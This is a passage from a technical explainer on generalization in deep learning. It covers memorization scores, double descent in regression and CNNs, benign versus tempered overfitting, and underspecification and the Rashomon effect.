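The theory also makes a more specific prediction, that single training images should determine whether the network classifies particular test images correctly. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet. These involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training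 image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. This is good evidence that memorizing rare examples helps networks classify similar new ones, but weaker evidence that memorization accounts for much of their accuracy, since the pairs affect fewer than 3% of test images.

In an experiment by Arpit and colleagues, regularization techniques such as dropout made it harder for networks to fit noise but did not reduce their accuracy on real data, which suggested that memorization was unnecessary. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%. A gap that large means that they had memorized many labels. Only two techniques prevented a near-perfect fit, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

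Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that the leave-one-out score measures whether a network can generalize to an example from the rest of the data, rather than whether it has memorized that example. If a training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a kiwi, leaving out either one changes little, because the other remains. Both photographs therefore get low scores even if the network has memorized them.

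Their alternative is a random label prediction head, an extra layer trained to predict each training image's random label from the network's features, much as in Becker and Risse's experiment. The network itself trains on the true labels, so the extra layer succeeds only to the extent that the features identify individual images. On CIFAR-100, the layer's success on an image had almost no correlation with the leave-one-out score (0.08). The head evidently measures whether the network's features identify an image, while the leave-one-out score measures whether the network must train on that image to predict its label correctly.

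Becker and colleagues also used the extra layer to suppress memorization, by penalizing features from which it could predict the random labels. On ImageNet, this raised a vision transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels every epoch so that there was nothing to memorize. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered the test accuracy of both a Wide ResNet and a transformer, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture.

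They explain the contrast by how well the sample covers each class. The features that a class's training images share are likely to hold for new images if there are many examples, but may be coincidental if there are few. In that case, a new image may resemble one memorized example more than the class as a whole. Accordingly, the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset. On a version of ImageNet with some deliberately rare classes, the penalty stopped the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images. It substantially improved accuracy when they added wrong labels to ordinary ImageNet.

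These results broadly support Feldman, but the CIFAR-100 test set contains near-copies of training images, so memorization helps test accuracy for a reason unrelated to rare subtypes. Becker and colleagues found that the penalty did less harm on a version without the copies. The penalty also suppressed memorization only partly. When they applied it to just the transformer's last layer, memorization increased in the earlier layers.

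### Networks that memorized the same labels

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, asked how quickly CNNs memorize and what they do with unseen images. They trained networks with three convolutional layers and one dense hidden layer on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, using true labels, random labels or random pixels.

For the first question, they trained on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 95%. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the results followed

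t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

The constant b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, while a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. With n = 3,125 and b = 75,000, the formula a + b/n gives 34.7 + 24 = 58.7 epochs for random labels. For the full 50,000 images, the second term falls to 1.5. Memorizing a larger set therefore takes fewer presentations of each image, even though the random labels have nothing in common.

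Attri and Guth do not identify the cause. With their batches of 108 images, the second term, b/n epochs, is about 700 training steps for any n, so it could be a fixed start-up period that takes fewer epochs when the dataset is larger. They ran each setting only once and treat the formula as a summary of their measurements, not a general law. Arpit and colleagues found the opposite trend in dense networks trained on handwritten digits, which needed more epochs when there were more examples, especially when many of the inputs were noise.

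For the second question, Attri and Guth trained 20 CNNs in each condition on all 50,000 images. Within a condition, the networks differed only in their initial weights. For each image, they compared the probabilities p₁, …, p₂₀ that the networks gave to the ten classes, using the entropy H(p) = −10 Σ p log₁₀ p, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 10 for a uniform one:

disagreement = H(average of the pₘ) − average of the H(pₘ)

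The disagreement is 0 if all 20 networks give the same probabilities, and 10 if each network is certain but their choices spread evenly over the ten classes.

Networks trained on true labels disagreed little with one another on both training and new images. Networks trained on the same random labels diverged for a while during training, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across different initial weights, the labels given to a new image were spread evenly over the ten classes. The contrast was even sharper with random pixels.

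This rules out a simple account of memorization, in which every network gives a new image the label of the closest training image, using the same measure of distance. Such networks would agree on every new image. The networks trained on random labels did disagree somewhat less than they would have if each had picked a class independently, which may reflect a shared response to the structure of photographs. But the comparison assumes all the networks are equally confident, so the difference is only weak evidence for this.

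A perfect fit determines a network's outputs on the 50,000 training images but not on any others. In the construction of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, choosing a different direction changes the order of the images along the line and gives a different function that fits just as well. When the labels are random, no pattern connects the training images to new ones, and the initial weights determine the function's values between the training images. Networks trained on the true labels had the same architecture and could have differed just as much, yet they mostly agreed on new images. The fit can't explain this agreement, since it was just as close for random labels, so the agreement must come from patterns in the true labels that training finds from many different starting points.

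## When a perfect fit to the training data does no harm

The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had about 33 weights for every training image and fitted every CIFAR-10 training label, yet it classified 85.8% of new images correctly. In the regression formulas, the error on new inputs grows without limit as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, but regression, too, behaves very differently once it has more parameters than examples.

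### Regression with more parameters than examples

When parameters outnumber examples, the error on new inputs depends on which of the many exact fits the method returns. Gradient descent from zero returns the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weight vector, so the vector never gains a component perpendicular to all of them. Such a component would make the vector longer without changing any training prediction, so the exact fit that lacks it is the shortest. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to return one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well.

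Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the expected error of this method for independent, normally distributed inputs with mean zero and variance one. The variance term is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1

σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1

and it is infinite in between. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, it is 10 at 90 parameters and 11.1 at 110, but only 0.11 at 1,000.

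The variance falls because the extra dimensions let the regression fit the noise with small changes to the weights. With 1,000 parameters, each training input is a vector with a squared length of about 1,000, while the inner product of two different inputs is typically about 32, so they are nearly perpendicular. The regression can fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's input to the weights. This hardly changes the prediction for a new input, which is also nearly perpendicular to that training input. With 100 parameters, there are just enough dimensions for the 100 training inputs to be linearly independent. Some combination of them nearly cancels out, but the same combination of their noise terms does not, so only very large weights can fit the noise.

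A low variance doesn't guarantee a low error, however. The training inputs span only n of the p dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution misses any part of the true weights that lies outside them. If S is the sum of the squared true weights, this adds a squared bias of S(1 − n/p). The table takes S = 5, so the signal is five times as strong as the noise, and assumes that the regression includes every input that affects the label:

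| Parameters | Variance | Squared bias | Expected error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| None (always predict 0) | 0 | 5 | 6 |

With 1,000 parameters, the regression fits all the noise with almost no harm, but it also learns very little. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that the lowest error in this setting always occurs below the threshold p = n.

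The second descent can go lower than the first if adding parameters also adds missing information. In an example by Belkin and colleagues, 100 inputs affect the label, there are 40 training examples, and the regression uses a random subset of the inputs. With S = 1 and σ² = 1/25, their formula gives an error of 1.04 with no inputs, 1.72 with 20, about 26 with 38, 1.57 with 60, and 0.67, the lowest, with all 100. But if the jth input's true weight is proportional to 1/j and the regression adds inputs in that order, the error falls to 0.12 with 14 inputs, compared with 0.67 for all 100. Overparameterization helps in the random-subset case only because the statistician doesn't know which inputs matter.

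The peak also depends on having no regularization. Hastie and colleagues compared the minimum-norm solution with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. When the inputs are independent and have equal variance, ridge regression with a well-tuned penalty has a lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of parameters to examples, and the peak disappears. They got a different result in a model where many inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. Each added input gives more information about the same quantities, the error keeps falling as p grows, and with very many inputs the best penalty is zero. Photographs probably resemble the second model more, since one object or light source affects many pixels.

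Choosing the minimum-norm solution does not guarantee that interpolation is harmless. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) gives one example in which that solution predicts well and another in which it predicts extremely poorly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the decomposition into bias and variance remains exact in all these cases. The expectation that variance must keep rising with the number of parameters does not hold.

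### Double descent in convolutional networks

Researchers use the name double descent for this pattern, in which the test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) credits Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal with proposing it as a general phenomenon. That group had found it in random forests, in regression on random features, and in dense networks trained on small image and speech datasets. Nakkiran and colleagues then looked for it in larger networks, including CNNs.

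"Deep Double Descent" varied the width (the number of filters per layer) of an 18-layer ResNet and trained each version on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 15% of the training labels wrong. Test error peaked at the width at which the network could just fit the training set, then fell as the networks grew wider. Without label noise, test error on CIFAR-10 plateaued instead of peaking, but on CIFAR-100 it peaked even with the original labels. A simpler five-layer CNN also showed a peak on CIFAR-100.

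More wrong labels, more training images and data augmentation all moved the peak in test error towards wider networks, because each makes the training set harder to fit. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured complexity by what a whole training procedure can fit. Their effective model complexity is the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches a training error close to zero, on average. They expect the peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. Unlike Rademacher complexity, this measure depends on the true labels and on the length of training. But they had no principled way to decide how small the training error must be, or how close the two numbers must be, so their hypothesis is easier to fit to past results than to test on new ones.

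Longer training raises the effective model complexity, so the hypothesis implies that a single network can pass through the same stages during one run. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of narrow ResNets fell throughout training. For intermediate ones it followed the textbook U-shaped curve, and for wide ones it fell, rose, and fell again. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping at that minimum would have produced a worse network.

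Adding data can move a network into the range where it can only just fit its training set and test error peaks. For five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, quadrupling the number of training images did not improve test error over a range of widths, though it did no reported harm. The result was stronger in translation experiments with transformers, where going from 4,000 to 18,000 training samples made some models worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in regression. With 100 parameters, S = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas above give an expected error of 4.5 with 50 examples, 11.5 with 90, and 2.0 with 200.

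Stopping training at the best epoch removes most of these double descent effects. Nakkiran and colleagues saw one exception, in ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise, and never saw more data hurt a network stopped at the best epoch. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent therefore matters little in practice, and notes that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how vision transformers improve with size. Test loss can also rise again after the second descent. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that this happens in very wide networks when there is enough label noise for the sample size, and that an intermediate width is then best.

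These experiments refute the prediction that a CNN large enough to fit every training label must do worse than a smaller one, but they don't show that fitting wrong labels is harmless. A very wide network can have a lower test error than a network at the peak of the test-error curve, and still have a higher test error than it would have had without fitting the wrong labels.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

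To measure the harm, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, ask what happens to a learning method's error as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. They took the word "benign" from work on linear regression by Bartlett and colleagues, and added an intermediate category. If R* is the lowest error that any predictor can achieve and there are K equally common classes, the categories are:

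| Category | Limit of the classification error | Limit of the squared error in regression | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | R* | R* | A vote among a slowly growing number of nearest neighbours |
| Tempered | Between R* and 1 − 1/K | Finite but above R* | Copying the label of the single nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing | Infinite | Least squares with as many parameters as examples |

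The categories also cover methods that don't interpolate, such as the vote in the first row. An interpolating method in the benign category fits all the noise in its sample, but this raises the true error by an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In that sense, the method doesn't overfit in the limit.

For minimum-norm regression with infinitely many inputs, the category depends on how quickly the variance λⱼ of the inputs shrinks from one principal direction to the next. If λⱼ is proportional to j^(−s) with s above 1, Mallinar and colleagues find that the error tends to sσ², compared with a minimum of σ². With s = 1.5, the error is therefore 50% above the minimum, however many examples there are. Shrinkage slightly slower than any such power gives a benign fit, a condition that Bartlett and colleagues had already found. Much faster shrinkage gives a catastrophic fit. Slow shrinkage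 leaves many weak directions, which absorb the noise as the surplus dimensions do in the example with 1,000 parameters.

Some kernel methods, which amount to regression on infinitely many features of the input, have s = 1 + 1/d for data of dimension d, as does an idealized model of very wide dense networks. Their excess error tends to σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance for ten-dimensional data, so interpolation does less harm in higher dimensions. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that nobody had proved exact, but simulations matched it closely.

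Mallinar and colleagues then tested CNNs directly and found evidence that those trained to interpolation are tempered. They trained Wide ResNets to fit a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, with different shares of the labels flipped and with increasingly large training sets. Test error on correctly labelled images rose with the share of flipped labels. As the training set grew, the curve relating the two stabilised instead of falling to zero. ResNets trained on all ten classes, and on a two-class version of the SVHN house numbers, behaved similarly.

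In these classification experiments, the curves of test error against the share of flipped training labels seemed to approach a straight line with slope one, so flipping a further 10% of the labels adds about 10 percentage points of test error. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image adds error at the same rate, because it reproduces a wrong label whenever the nearest image has one. Interpolating CNNs are far more accurate than that method on clean data, but they seem no better protected against wrong labels.

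On the house numbers, ResNets that stopped training at the best epoch came close to zero test error as the sample grew, even with a sizeable share of wrong labels. Training until the network fits the noise is therefore overfitting in the strict sense, since the same network has a lower true error earlier in training. The datasets were at most moderate in size, so conclusions about the limit of infinite data are extrapolations. Mallinar and colleagues also leave open whether interpolating networks might be benign on other tasks.

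### Images made of a signal patch and a noise patch

Regression has a single best fit or a simple rule for choosing among the exact fits, but the loss of a CNN is non-convex, so a proof has to follow training step by step. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* for very simple images. Each image has a label y of +1 or −1 and two patches, in random order, of d numbers each. One patch is the signal yμ, where μ is a fixed vector, so the signal is the same throughout a class and reversed in the other class. The other patch, ξ, is normally distributed noise with variance σₚ² in each direction perpendicular to μ, so its length is about σₚ√d.

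The network has one layer, with m filters for the label +1 and m for −1. Each filter computes its inner product with each of the two patches, sets negative results to zero and raises the rest to a power q above 2. The output is the average response of the +1 filters minus that of the −1 filters. A classifier can fit the training labels by learning μ or by recognizing each image's noise patch, but only learning μ also works on new images.

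Every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of μ and of the training noise patches to each filter. At any time, then, a filter consists of three parts:

filter = initial random weights + a component along μ + Σᵢ (a component along ξᵢ)

Let a be a filter's inner product with the signal and b its inner product with one noise patch, when both are positive. With learning rate α, and leaving out constant factors, each early step increases them by

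a: (α/m) × a^(q−1) × ‖μ‖²

b: (α/nm) × b^(q−1) × ‖ξ‖²

The result depends on the extra factor of 1/n for the noise. This factor arises because all n images contain the signal, so their contributions add up, while each noise patch occurs in only one image.

Both quantities start out small, in proportion to the lengths ‖μ‖ and ‖ξ‖, and each grows faster the larger it gets. The first to reach a substantial size reduces the training loss, which weakens the gradient and leaves the other close to its starting value. Solving the two growth rules shows that the noise takes longer than the signal by a factor of about

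n × (‖μ‖ / σₚ√d)^q

If this number is large, the filters learn the signal, and both the training loss and the test loss become small. If it is much smaller than 1, the filters memorize the noise patches, and the test loss stays above a constant although the training loss still goes to zero. With q = 3 and a signal one-tenth as long as the noise, the switch from memorizing noise to learning the signal happens at roughly 1,000 images, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

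In the favourable case, the filters barely memorize anything. The training labels are all correct, so the network can fit them using the signal alone. This explains how a network can have the capacity to memorize without using it, but it doesn't show that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, dealt with wrong labels. They flipped each label with a small probability p, let the noise point in any direction, and used the ordinary activation, which only replaces negative numbers with zero. To fit an image with a flipped label, the filters now have to memorize its noise patch. Kou and colleagues proved that the training loss still goes to zero and that, for some constants C₁, C₂ and C₃,

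if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σₚ⁴d, then test error ≤ p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / C₂σₚ⁴d)

if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σₚ⁴d, then test error ≥ p + 0.1

The same share of test labels is flipped, so the lowest possible test error is p. Above the threshold, the network fits every flipped training label, yet its test error still approaches p.

The form of the threshold comes from comparing a filter's responses to the signal patch and the noise patch of a new image. With the ordinary activation, the filter's signal and noise components grow together. Since all n images contribute to the signal component, it is larger than the component for each noise patch by a factor of about n‖μ‖²/(σₚ²d). A new noise patch is nearly perpendicular to each memorized one, with a relative overlap of about 1/√d. The n overlaps have random signs, so their sum is only about √(n/d). Dividing the signal response by the noise response gives √n‖μ‖²/(σₚ²√d), whose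 square is the quantity in the theorem.

If each patch has a million numbers and σₚ = 1, the noise patches have a length of about 1,000. With 100 images, the threshold is then a signal length of 10, or 1% of the noise length, ignoring constants. With 400 images, it falls to about 7. A faint signal can therefore outweigh a lot of memorized noise if the signal recurs in every image and the noise does not.

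Real images break several of the assumptions behind these theorems:

- The dimension must be enormous. Kou and colleagues need d to exceed a multiple of n², or at least 2.5 billion numbers per patch for 50,000 images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues need d to grow as m⁴n⁴.
- Every image of a class contains exactly the same signal, whereas real classes have rare subtypes and no single pattern common to all their images.
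- The noise has no relation to the true label, but the background of a photograph often does.
- The network has a single layer of trained filters, so it can't build complex features out of simple ones.

*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) relaxes the third assumption. Its noise patches have a different covariance in each class, to match measurements on real datasets, and need not be normally distributed. This could change the role of memorization, because a memorized noise patch may resemble the noise in new images of the same class. Each image still has two patches, the signal is still identical throughout each class, and the network still has two layers.

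The first assumption is probably the main reason the theory and the experiments disagree. Above the threshold, the network of Kou and colleagues would make almost no mistakes on correctly labelled test images, but the ResNets of Mallinar and colleagues made more mistakes each time label noise increased. Mallinar and colleagues point out that most proofs of benign overfitting require fewer examples than dimensions, while in practice the dimension of a task is fixed and the sample can keep growing. The theory shows that a CNN can interpolate its training data without harm, but only under conditions far from those of ordinary image classification.

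### Whether deep networks defy statistics

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiment that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization, and they repeated the claim in 2021. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that no rethinking was needed. He traces double descent back to physicists' work on simple networks in 1989, and argues that older statistical theory already explains how a model can fit its training data perfectly and still generalize, provided that one doesn't judge the model by the full range of data it could fit.

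Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. On data from a simple curve, the fit relies on the low-order terms and predicts well. On pure noise, the same model uses the high-order terms and fits every point. Wilson calls the penalty a soft inductive bias because it favours simple solutions without excluding complex ones. Weight sharing in a CNN is a hard inductive bias because it rules out every dense layer whose weights differ between positions.

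The corresponding theory replaces the count of candidates in the earlier bound with a preference among them. Before seeing the data, assign each classifier h a weight π(h), with all the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − η,

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/η)) / 2n ) for every h at once

If π gives M classifiers equal weight, ln(1/π(h)) is ln M, much as before. But if π gives more weight to classifiers with short descriptions, a network that compresses to C bits has ln(1/π(h)) of about 0.69C, regardless of how many parameters it has or what else its architecture could fit.

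Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound can distinguish a network trained on true labels from one that fits random labels. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information about them, so the bound on its error exceeds 100%. A network trained on true labels can be far more compressible. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues, who used a related method to obtain a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights. The formula above would give the same value for a network that made no training errors and compressed to just under 4,000 bits.

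Wilson is right that nothing in these results contradicts statistics. Minimum-norm regression shows double descent, his polynomial can fit noise and still learn a simple curve, and bounds that measure compressibility distinguish true labels from random ones. The rule of thumb in some textbooks that a model with zero training error will usually predict poorly is wrong. Zhang and colleagues were also right that capacity bounds can't explain why CNNs generalize, and the rule that larger models overfit more was misleading for anyone designing a CNN.

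But Wilson's account explains less than his title suggests. The 16.6% bound is well above the error of good networks, such as the five-layer CNN of Nakkiran and colleagues, which at its standard width misclassifies fewer than 10% of CIFAR-10 test images. The bound also shows only that a compressible network with few training errors will generalize, not why training finds one. Wilson proposes that training finds one because, in large networks, settings of the weights that generalize well far outnumber those that don't. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low and got networks that generalized about as well as ones trained in the usual way. If so, the bias toward simple solutions comes mainly from the architecture, and stochastic gradient descent contributes less than many researchers assume. Wilson calls it an open question why this bias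 is stronger in larger networks.

He also uses "benign overfitting" more loosely than Mallinar and colleagues. One of his examples is a Gaussian process, a method that puts probabilities directly on functions, which fits CIFAR-10 with some labels altered and still generalizes reasonably. Its accuracy falls steadily as more labels are altered, as it did for the CNNs of Zhang and colleagues. Classical statistics would predict that fitting noise reduces accuracy, and it still does in networks with far more weights than images, though by much less than the regression formulas for models below the threshold suggested.

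## Underspecification as many solutions with the same error

When infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training set exactly, a held-out test set can often show that some predict better than others, but it can't distinguish between solutions that do equally well on it. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many such solutions. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues apply the term to a whole pipeline, meaning everything an engineer does to train and validate a predictor.

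The solutions in question belong to the near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set:

near-optimal set = { h in H : R(h) ≤ lowest R in H + ε }

Here H is a class of predictors, such as every setting of the weights of one ResNet, R is the true error, and ε is a small tolerance. With a test set of 10,000 images, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is well within the noise, so in practice ε cannot be much smaller than that. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines the set by training error instead, but for linear classifiers, whose training and test errors are close. The substitution fails for CNNs because two networks can both fit every training label and have quite different true errors.

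*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those their pipeline enforces. An engineer may want a network that recognizes a cow by its shape and works on images from a new camera, but the training loss and the test score enforce only average performance on the training distribution.

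### Underdetermined equations and the Rashomon effect

The equation w₁ + w₂ = 1 has infinitely many solutions because it places one condition on two unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues introduce underspecification through systems of linear equations like this one. Statisticians call a closely related problem non-identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it imply different distributions of the data. If two values imply the same distribution, no sample, however large, can show which one is correct.

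Breiman (2001) gave the best-known statement of this problem for predictive models. He called it the "Rashomon effect", after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. In his simplest example, a regression may use any five of 30 variables. Of the about 140,000 possible subsets, many usually come within 1% of the lowest error, and each suggests that a different set of variables is important. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

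Breiman was mostly worried about explanation. If a dozen regressions fit equally well, nobody should infer the causes of the outcome from just one of them. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, likewise concludes that statisticians could not determine which model generated the data. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that the Rashomon effect matters even when users need only predictions, because they usually need more than average accuracy on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. He adds that he noticed only after finishing the 2020 study, which compared networks trained with different seeds, that Breiman had run a small version of the same experiment.

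### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose that the correct label y is a number equal to an input x₁, and that in training a second input x₂ always equals x₁. In a photograph of an animal, x₁ could stand for the animal's shape and x₂ for the ground behind it. Both have mean zero and variance one. A linear model then predicts

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁

and every pair of weights that adds up to one has zero error, both on the training set and on any held-out example from the same distribution.

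Now let x₂ vary independently of x₁, with the same mean and variance. For weights that add up to one, the prediction differs from the label by w₂(x₂ − x₁), so the mean squared error is

w₂² × E[(x₂ − x₁)²] = 2w₂²

| w₁ | w₂ | Error when x₂ = x₁ | Error when x₂ is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

After the shift, a model that relies entirely on x₂ does worse than one that always predicts 0, which would have an error of 1.

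The starting weights decide where on this line training ends. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. Starting from zero leads to (0.5, 0.5), the minimum-norm solution. Starting from (0.6, −0.2) leads to (0.9, 0.1), with an error of 0.02 after the shift, but starting from (−0.2, 0.6) leads to (0.1, 0.9), with an error of 1.62. These two starts are equally likely if both initial weights come from the same distribution.

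The calculation extends to any number of inputs. Let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the training inputs, and let v be a direction in which they do not vary, in the sense that vᵀx = 0 for every one of them. Adding v to the weights changes no prediction, so the cost in training is

E[(vᵀx)²] = vᵀΣv = 0

If the inputs in deployment have second-moment matrix Σ′, the same change to the weights produces a mean squared change of vᵀΣ′v in the predictions. This equals the extra error if the original weights are still correct after the shift. In the example, v = (−w₂, w₂) and Σ′ is the identity matrix, so the extra error is again 2w₂². The extra error depends on the size of the arbitrary component and on how much the new inputs vary along it.

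Dense networks trained on handwritten digits have free directions of this kind. If the corner pixels are black (value 0) in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to them receive no gradient and keep their random initial values, unless weight decay shrinks them. If a scanner then left a white mark in the corner, these weights would add random numbers to the input of the next layer. In a CNN, the filter that passes over the corner also passes over the digit, so training adjusts all its weights. Weight sharing removes these free directions, but it doesn't determine whether a network relies on an animal's shape or on the grass behind it.

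The formula still holds approximately for a small change v in the weights of a CNN. The output f(x; w) changes by about vᵀ∇f(x; w), where ∇f is the vector of slopes of the output with respect to the weights, so the second-moment matrix of these slopes replaces Σ. The formula may not hold for large changes, and two trained CNNs usually have very different weights.

### Nearly collinear inputs and the size of the sample

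Real inputs seldom agree perfectly. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ have a correlation ρ of 0.99 in training, that the label is x₁ plus noise of variance σ² = 1, and that least squares estimates both weights from n examples. Only the part of x₂ that x₁ does not predict carries information about w₂, and this part has a variance of 1 − ρ². The variance of the estimate is therefore about

Var(ŵ₂) = σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

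With ρ = 0.99, 1 − ρ² is 0.0199, so the variance is about fifty times as large as it would be for uncorrelated inputs. With 100 examples, the standard deviation of ŵ₂ is 0.71 instead of 0.1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about fifty times as many examples.

The held-out error gives almost no sign of this. On the training distribution, the excess of the expected error over the noise is still σ²p/n, or 2/100, whatever the correlation. If x₂ becomes independent of x₁, the excess is 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). The table leaves out small corrections for random inputs, and for perfectly correlated inputs it uses the minimum-norm solution:

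| Correlation in training | Examples | Excess error on the training distribution | Excess error when x₂ is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.02 | 1.005 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.5001 |

At a correlation of 0.99, overfitting and underspecification occur together. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ in held-out error by only 0.02, so a modest tolerance puts both in the near-optimal set, although their errors after the shift differ by 2. Because their errors on the training distribution are so close, noise in the sample determines where the estimate falls on the line through them. This ordinary fitting of noise adds very little error on the training distribution but a lot under shift, because it moves the weights in a direction along which the training inputs barely vary.

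More data from the same distribution reduces overfitting to noise. At a correlation of 0.99, it also eventually determines the weights, because x₁ and x₂ sometimes disagree and the label then follows x₁. At a correlation of 1 they never disagree, so the error after the shift stays at 0.5 for any number of examples. For an image classifier, the effect of more data depends on whether the distribution contains cows on beaches, and how many. A million more photographs of cows on grass would reduce overfitting, but the network could still rely on the grass.

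The random seed can affect the learned weights even when the data determine a single best set of weights. Along the direction in which x₁ and x₂ differ, the inputs have an average squared size of only 1 − ρ = 0.01, so gradient descent moves the weights very slowly in that direction. A run that stops early can have close to the best held-out error while its weights still depend on their random initial values.

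Near-collinearity occurs naturally in genetics. Variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so within one population either of two neighbours may predict a trait about equally well. These correlations differ between populations, so a score built on one neighbour may still predict the trait in another population when a score built on the other does not. D'Amour and Heller report that underspecification affected how well such genetic risk scores transferred between populations.

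### Two random-feature networks with the same risk

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple neural network, the random-feature model, mathematically. It has one hidden layer, whose weights W stay at their random initial values, and training adjusts only the output weights θ:

f(x) = θᵀ s(Wx)

where s is the non-linear function. The seed enters through W, and once W is fixed, training is a regression on the outputs of the hidden layer. Take two networks with independent draws of W and train them on the same data. When the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples are all large, the two have almost exactly the same risk, or expected squared error, on the training distribution. But someone who knows the W of one network can choose a small shift of the inputs that hurts that network in particular, and under this shift it has about three times the risk.

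A linear calculation shows how a small shift could do so much. Suppose that a model's weights differ from the true ones by a vector e, and that the d inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. The excess error is then ‖e‖², which depends on the length of e but not on its direction. Adding a constant vector of length Δ to every input, pointing along e, raises the excess error to

‖e‖² + Δ²‖e‖² = (1 + Δ²)‖e‖²

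With Δ = √2, the shift triples the excess error. An input with d = 3,072 numbers, as in a CIFAR-10 image, has a typical length of about 55, so the shift is less than 3% of the input's length. If a second model has an equally long error vector perpendicular to e, the shift leaves its error unchanged.

Unlike in the collinear example, the training inputs in this calculation vary in every direction. The two models have the same average error because it depends only on the length of the error vector, not its direction. More data would help by shortening both error vectors. The random-feature result also depends on a deliberately chosen shift. It proves that models with equal risk can differ greatly in robustness, but it doesn't show how often two networks would be separated by a natural shift, such as a new camera or a change of season, which isn't chosen to affect any particular network.

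### Different weights, different functions and different mistakes

Many different settings of a CNN's weights compute the same function. If two filters in a 64-filter layer are swapped, along with the corresponding weights in the next layer, the network gives exactly the same output for every possible image. The 64 filters have about 10⁸⁹ orderings, so the weights are non-identifiable, but the choice of ordering doesn't affect the network's predictions. In their 2020 abstract, D'Amour and colleagues wrote of "many predictors" with equally strong held-out performance, and in the journal version they wrote of "many distinct predictors". Reordered copies of one network are not distinct predictors in any useful sense, because they give the same output for every image.

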